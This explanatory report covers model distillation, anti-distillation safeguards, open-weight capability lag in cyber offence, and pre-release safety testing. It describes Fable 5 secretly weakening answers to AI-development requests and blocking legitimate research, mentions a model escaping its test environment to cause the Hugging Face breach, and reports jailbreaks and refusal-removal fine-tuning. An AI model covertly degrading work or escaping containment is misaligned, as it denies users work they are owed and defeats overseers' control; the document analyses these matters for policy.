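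A closed model can help train another model in ways other than supplying answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. Other companies allegedly used Claude to write practice tasks or clean up training data.

The most valuable material to take from a closed model is the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because a student model can learn from it how to work through a problem. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic found that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The comparison shows how much the full reasoning adds to the summaries,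 but not how much the student learned from the summaries.

### Whether a student inherits refusals

A student model can learn to refuse requests if its training data contains refusals, but it cannot acquire its teacher's classifiers, account checks or monitoring, which stay with the company that runs them.

The experiments on political censorship described earlier suggest that a student model learns to refuse if its training data includes a small number of refusals, and mostly doesn't otherwise. Someone who collects answers to programming problems will get few refusals about weapons, and has good reason to discard any they find.

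Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". It presented no measurements for either statement. The censorship results make the claim plausible for the refusals a student model might learn from its teacher, but the student's developer can also add its own refusal training.

When Anthropic accused companies of distilling Claude in February, it attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, far more than to any other company. Yet a MiniMax model was among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, though the pilot did not establish whether the model had learned from Claude or where its refusals came from. Anthropic also accused Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 had weak safeguards against cyber misuse. The safety of a distilled model therefore depends heavily on what its developer does after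 distillation.

A developer can even use a closed model to train its own model to follow restrictions that the closed model lacks. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects.

### Terms of service and account checks

Distillation is not illegal in itself. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. However, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit training competing systems without permission.

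Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. People in China buy access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. According to Anthropic, these networks rely on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys (the passwords that let a program use the service). Terms of service do little to deter someone who opened an account under a false name, so Anthropic has to find the accounts.

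Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, because a single request may not look suspicious. For example, any business could instruct a model to act as an expert data analyst, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on that instruction from hundreds of accounts. It also compares payment methods, timing and technical details of the connections. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Anthropic then tries to link the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them at once.

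The people behind such campaigns adapt quickly. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Twenty-six exchanges a day

In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. eWeek reported these figures in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over the 44 days, or only roughly 26 a day.

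A programmer could easily send 26 requests in a working day, and an automated coding assistant can send more than that for one task. If Anthropic set a daily limit low enough to stop these accounts, it would also cut off many ordinary customers. Other campaigns that Anthropic has described would be as hard to detect by volume alone, or harder:

| Activity that Anthropic alleges | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
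|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 44 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 850 |

An account in use probably sent more requests than its average, which is calculated as if every account were active throughout. Anthropic closed some accounts during that time, and the operators opened others. The last row shows how uneven the traffic could be. An account that sends 850 requests in a day is easier to notice, though a company that has built a product on Claude may well send more.

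Anthropic later counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals can't be added.

Proxy services also mix distillation with genuine use. One network that did this ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Because those requests came from real customers, nothing in their wording could have revealed that anyone would use the answers to train a model.

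According to Gupta's *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that such accounts usually become identifiable only after much of the damage is done. A ban stops further collection, but the operators keep the answers they already have. If they train an open-weight model on those answers and publish it, other developers can train their own models on its answers without an account at any closed-model company.

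### Hiding the reasoning

Because distillers are hard to identify, Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful to them. The service returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and users can read only a summary. Users send the encrypted reasoning back with their next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Some distillers found ways to make Claude reveal the original reasoning.

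Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the company introduced in response. When encrypted reasoning is sent back, the service returns an error if the conversation around it doesn't match the one that produced it. The check applies to everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and several other models it applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On some models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it again, so distillers cannot simply move the reasoning they have collected to a new account after a ban.

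In October, Anthropic described two other layers of protection it had added. A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

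Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a fall of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. The figure measures the number of reasoning tokens they extract, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It does not cover final answers and summaries, which a student model can still learn from. The estimate also depends on Anthropic recognising distillers, so it will miss any who have learned to look like ordinary customers.

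Even so, a drop of at least nine-tenths in the most valuable material is substantial. It may force a distiller to work with summaries, collect for much longer, or choose another teacher model. But the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, so a tenth of a very large collection could still be useful.

These safeguards also create some problems for honest customers. Many programs shorten or rearrange earlier parts of a long conversation, and developers may have to rewrite these programs to pass the new check. They can drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude may then need many more tokens to finish the task. Customers still pay for innocent requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens.

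Distillers can also turn to other closed models. Anthropic says that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to learn from Fable's cybersecurity skills before it released its GLM 5.3 model. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, so Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, a closed model's safeguards limited what an open-weight developer could take from that model. They did not stop the developer from getting similar material elsewhere, so Anthropic has urged other model developers and hosts to adopt similar defences. It has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, but a company that withholds a model from the public to protect it gives up most of its customers.

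### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic's report that month named seven. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the two accusations may rest partly on the same evidence.

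According to AsiaOne's report, US officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. They were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell them to distil American models.

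Many American companies share part of the Chinese view. In an industry letter against banning open-weight models, signatories including OpenAI said that policymakers should not confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. They called for specific legal and commercial remedies for misappropriation, according to *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA. They also rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material.

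Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, pointed out that the borrowing goes in both directions. Prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. But the Chinese companies published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

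The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much distillation improves a model's performance, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the central question. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most of them served to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. A developer may also discard many of the answers, or its model may already be able to do what they demonstrate.

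In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation considerably improved student models in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. But those results do not show how much Qwen or Kimi gained, since their developers had other data and methods too. Only those developers could measure that, by training the same model with and without the copied answers.

Distillation is also a limited way to catch up, because it cannot pass on all of a leading model's abilities and training the student still takes advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. On this evidence, better defences would probably slow open-weight developers that depend on distilling closed models, but not stop those with strong research of their own.

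### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

A developer can also use a closed model to write training software or design experiments. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments for its models and to research their architecture. This kind of work can help a competing model even if the developer never copies Claude's answers into a training set.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the software for the main training run, linking many machines for training, or designing chips for machine learning. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the details from the model's system card. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, without telling the user, by altering the prompt,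 steering the model's internal signals, or making small adjustments to its weights.

According to the system card, Fable answered these requests itself but gave weakened answers, so a researcher might have concluded that an idea was bad when the model was only helping less than it could. Contrary to the system card, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable silently passed the requests to a less capable model, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) gave a similar account.

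Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher for those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect around 30% of their requests, but AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from open-model advocates and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said it greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared it would hold back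 AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Fable would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with cybersecurity and biology requests, and API users would receive a reason. The restriction itself remained. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard by changing a blocked request until it passes, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic decided that hiding the safeguard was the wrong trade-off and warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while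 it improved the visible version.

The concern about probing is real, but hidden limits also damage trust in answers they don't affect. A customer who knows that the provider deliberately weakens some answers has reason to doubt any disappointing one. Safety researchers would have the same problem, since much of their work involves training and altering language models.

### Protecting the public or the company's lead

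Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because recent models can speed up the development of their successors, and it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms. It also told Fortune that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries erode that advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to speed up their work with Anthropic's latest model.

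Critics think Anthropic is protecting its business. It had confidentially filed to go public shortly before Fable's release, and its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. The Next Web also reported the complaint that Anthropic had trained Claude on copyrighted text from the internet before it began to restrict what others could collect from Claude.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected to the safety argument because Anthropic kept the right to use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. He argued that if the purpose was to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the strongest model should be the one to stop, because others would then only be catching up. Anthropic could answer that its own research is safer than that of companies with weaker safeguards, but outsiders could not verify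 that claim.

Amodei denied the broader charge in a July statement on Anthropic's website, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and describing those without dangerous abilities as a public good. Anthropic has also turned away paying customers to prevent distillation, which is consistent with a concern for safety but also with a desire to protect its lead.

The motives behind the rules are probably mixed, and looking at which developers they affect is more useful. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale attempt to copy a model's abilities without permission. Fraud and stolen API keys harm other people whatever the resulting model is like, so there are good reasons to stop them. But neither the ban on competing models nor the limits on AI development depend on how dangerous the new model would be. The ban also covers a developer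 that uses its own name, pays its bills and plans to release a model with excellent safeguards, and the limits applied to that developer too.

The safety case is much stronger for blocks on particular dangerous skills, such as the cybersecurity safeguards that Zhipu encountered, than for a general restriction on building language models. Targeted blocks withhold material that could make an open-weight model more harmful, without affecting most other work. A general restriction also affects people who study open models or try to make them safer, and Anthropic would need better evidence of danger to justify that.

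## How long a closed model's restrictions hold before open models catch up

Suppose Anthropic's safeguards stop someone from using Fable to break into a network. This protection lasts only until an open-weight model can do the same task, because the person can then download that model instead. The value of restricting a closed model therefore depends partly on how many months the protection lasts and what defenders do in that time.

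Some writers think open models already catch up too quickly for a closed model's restrictions to matter. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that nobody could still limit such skills to well-meaning users. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued more broadly in a discussion of Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a few companies run the strongest models and can block users or requests, which stops being true once comparable weights are public. The strength of this argument depends on how long open models actually take to catch up.

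### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To estimate it, a researcher takes an open-weight model's test score, s, and looks back for the first closed model that scored at least as well:

$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

Here t_open is the day the open-weight model's weights became public, and t_closed is the day the closed model came out.

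Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best one was then 93 days behind. The 64-day figure measures how long people waited for an open-weight model with that level of ability. The 93-day figure, the source of the common estimate of three months, grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

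The research group Epoch AI also tracks the lag. On its general index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025. For cybersecurity, Lee and Barry (2026) found a lag of six to seven months using a separate Epoch index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

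The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open-weight models with frontier models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. UK AISI repeated the comparison with newer models and harder networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026.

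| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best available since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
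| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on three better-protected networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last figure runs from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November.

### Why the estimates differ

The lag varies mostly by subject. In the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability when its weights came out and about five months behind in attacking networks. Developers can also influence the lag. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before it published the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 at attacking the UK networks.

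The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason for the lag. If Moonshot distilled Claude, it would have collected few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. Safeguards on a closed model could then lengthen the lag in the subjects they cover, but nobody outside Moonshot can check whether this happened.

The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, and Clark suspected that this happened with Kimi K3.

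Some tests are also too easy to separate the best models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results from August. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, which would suggest no lag. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether they can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Epoch AI found the same problem with early comparisons of closed models, where scores close to the maximum hid a large difference in exploit development.

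Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. UK AISI did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested in July, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

These differences make it hard to identify a trend. UK AISI's figure for the cybersecurity lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and the institute thinks it has stayed about the same since then. Epoch's average lag for general ability rose slightly. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind, compared with 71 days for the earlier Llama 3.1 405B and 95 days for the later Kimi K3.

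The lag also depends on a small number of developers. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models on 3 December, almost twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

When progress speeds up, open models can fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stays the same. The Decoder reports on a Lyptus Research study that measured models' cyber ability by how long the tasks they could complete would take a human. Since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months for the best models. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so they could manage tasks about half as long. At the slower pace measured from 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would have let them manage tasks about two-thirds as long.

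### The official test of Kimi K3

The most detailed official comparison is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before its weights were due. The two institutes could run only a small set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. The leading US models averaged 76%. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. Kimi K3 reached it for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest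 models reached it for an average of 20.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step path from initial access to full control. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
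| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole path once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. The network is easier to attack than most real ones because it was built with a route for the attacker, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alert has no consequences. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to.

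Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of this, and the institutes had switched off the service-level safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. The results therefore compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary user could get from them. Someone whom Fable's classifiers had blocked in July would have found Kimi K3 more useful for an attack, even though it was much weaker than Fable. For such users, a closed model's restrictions begin to lose their effect before open-weight models catch up.

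The ExploitBench figures soon became out of date. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% came only weeks later, although Z.ai may have run the test differently.

### One network, from April to July

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of April, UK AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the network, in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

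Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 111 days after the announcement. The lag was therefore a little under four months when measured by first completion. It was longer when measured by average progress, because Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, nearly six months before Kimi K3's weights were due.

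If an attacker can fail nine times unnoticed, their best attempt matters more than their average, because they need only one success. Repeated attempts are also cheap. UK AISI put the cost of a full run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the closed Opus models. If people are monitoring the network, they would probably notice nine failures and stop the attack, so average performance is the better guide.

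Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). That is a lot to find in a few months, but a flaw is dangerous until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

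Organisations outside the programme could use the time for the basic measures UK AISI recommended: regular updates, strict access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. A competent company could do much of this in a hundred days, but not every hospital and local council could.

In the December tests, UK AISI used networks with basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of these networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. Kimi also completed a harder version once, but neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi never refused and that each successful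 attack cost about $42. The lag had stayed roughly the same, but the networks that a freely available model could defeat had become better protected.

### What counts as added risk

The added risk from publishing an open-weight model, often called marginal risk, is the harm people can do with the model minus the harm they could have done without it. A dangerous answer from the model is therefore not enough to show that publishing it made anyone less safe. Any estimate of marginal risk depends on assumptions about what people already have.

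The recent models help much more with cybersecurity tasks than a search engine does. A search can find a description of a flaw, but the user still has to do the work, which would take an expert about 20 hours in the case of The Last Ones. The difference is smaller for requests that only need information, though Tech Against Terrorism's pilot found that models sometimes help more than a search there too.

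Each new open-weight model adds less risk when compared with the open-weight models people already have than when compared with having none. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. A developer deciding whether to publish can reasonably compare its model with existing ones, since withholding it does not remove them. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can look acceptable even though together they add a large risk. A government considering rules for all developers should therefore also compare the current situation with one in which no developer had published such models.

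Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic, which ran the tests, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and tested only simple techniques. More skilled attackers do sometimes get past closed models' safeguards, so publishing weights helps them less than it helps amateurs.

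Nathan Lambert has made the best-known case that the added risk is modest. Some weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he argued that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little seemed to have changed. He thought that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but the leak would have accelerated existing dangers rather than created a new kind. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states.

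A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October, and some people called it Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his position but admitted to being nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. The disagreement is partly about what would count as a disaster. It is also about timing, because a few quiet weeks after a release are weak evidence about what attackers will do once they have built tools around the model.

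There is less evidence for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, and that the model refused none of them. Developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can do in days, so the same lag of a few months may give less protection in biology.

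### Whether wide access favours defenders

A model that can find flaws in software helps the software's owner fix them as much as it helps an attacker exploit them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" and offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

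Closed models' safeguards can also hinder defenders. After a breach involving OpenAI's models in July, Hugging Face tried to use US frontier models in the investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, so a classifier may not be able to distinguish the two. Programmes for vetted users can solve this for organisations that joined before they were attacked.

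The main counterargument is that attackers can move faster. When a developer fixes a flaw in open-source software, the fix is often public before users receive it, and it shows where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model produced working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. Finding and fixing more flaws therefore also reveals more of them to attackers before users are protected. Lambert replies that an exploit is only part of an attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

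Both sides are probably right about different defenders. Wide access helps those who write software or employ a security team, because they can run the model on their own systems and act on the results. It does much less for people who depend on someone else's updates, or who run old equipment that no longer gets any. Those people benefit more from delay, if the companies they depend on use the extra time.

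Giving defenders a strong model before everyone else seems better than restricting it permanently or releasing it to everyone immediately. Developers of open-weight models can do this too. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks. However, Mozilla's unshipped fixes suggest that two weeks is too short for many repairs to reach users.

### What the record of misuse shows

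*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, lists three notable intrusions in which AI did much of the work. The first, which Anthropic reported in 2025, was a large espionage campaign that used Anthropic's closed model, Claude. The second, the breach at Hugging Face, began when a model escaped from its test environment, so it was an accident rather than misuse by an outsider. The third was an August 2026 campaign by suspected Chinese attackers against government organisations in an Asian country.

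The third is probably the attack on Taiwan's government that Axios reported that month. Researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. An agent is usually a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model. Axios did not name the model, so it may or may not have been open-weight.

Everyday crime seems to have changed less. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks. He had seen no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws, and thought this was because old ones still worked well enough. If so, the strongest models have so far given ordinary criminals little extra help, but that could change quickly once a model can run a whole attack cheaply and reliably.

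This record would understate the role of open-weight models even if investigators were thorough. Anthropic could discover the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service. When attackers run a model privately, investigators have to infer its involvement from traces on the victim's network. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against a sudden disaster, but only weak evidence that attackers are not using open-weight models.

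## Testing and legal conditions before weights are published

A closed model's lead ends when another developer publishes the weights of a model that matches it. Before publication, that developer holds the only set of weights, so one decision by the developer, or by a regulator with power over it, applies to every copy. After publication, hosts and websites can each decide only about their own copies.

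Publishing a dangerous model is therefore harder to correct than withholding a harmless one. A developer that holds back a harmless model for a month may lose users to a competitor, but it can end the delay at any time. Once it has published a model, it cannot recall the weights, and attackers can keep working on them for years with better methods and cheaper computing than anyone had on the day of release. A model that only just passes a safety test may not stay safe, so the test needs a margin.

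### A release test in four steps

For earlier releases of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, the developers estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this covers only the released version, which attackers can change. A fuller test has four steps:

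1. Measure the model's dangerous abilities against a threshold chosen in advance.
2. Try to remove the model's safeguards and strengthen those abilities, with the money and skill a plausible attacker would have.
3. Measure again, and compare the result with the threshold and with models that people can already get.
4. Publish the weights, publish a reduced version, give access in stages, or withhold the model.

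OpenAI, where Wallace and colleagues work, ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. It assumed an attacker who had technical experts, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. OpenAI's "High" threshold is the point at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

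The team first trained the model to stop refusing. The model then refused almost no unsafe prompts and did about as well as before on a hard science exam. Next, the team tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with exercises from hacking competitions.

One biology test shows why the second measurement matters. The released model scored zero on long written questions because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts. Part of the gain on such tests came from the model no longer refusing, and part came from greater ability. The model still fell far short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

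OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the High threshold. The altered model scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. gpt-oss also scored below o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even a well-equipped attacker could not raise the model to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

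Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored highest, about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. The other models had not been given the same extra training, so this comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available, and OpenAI published the weights.

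The test also revealed a weak safeguard. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. A developer therefore cannot assume a filter has worked without measuring its effect. The result does not show that filtering fails in general, because halving the material on a subject is much milder than removing it, as Deep Ignorance did.

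### What the outside review could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six.

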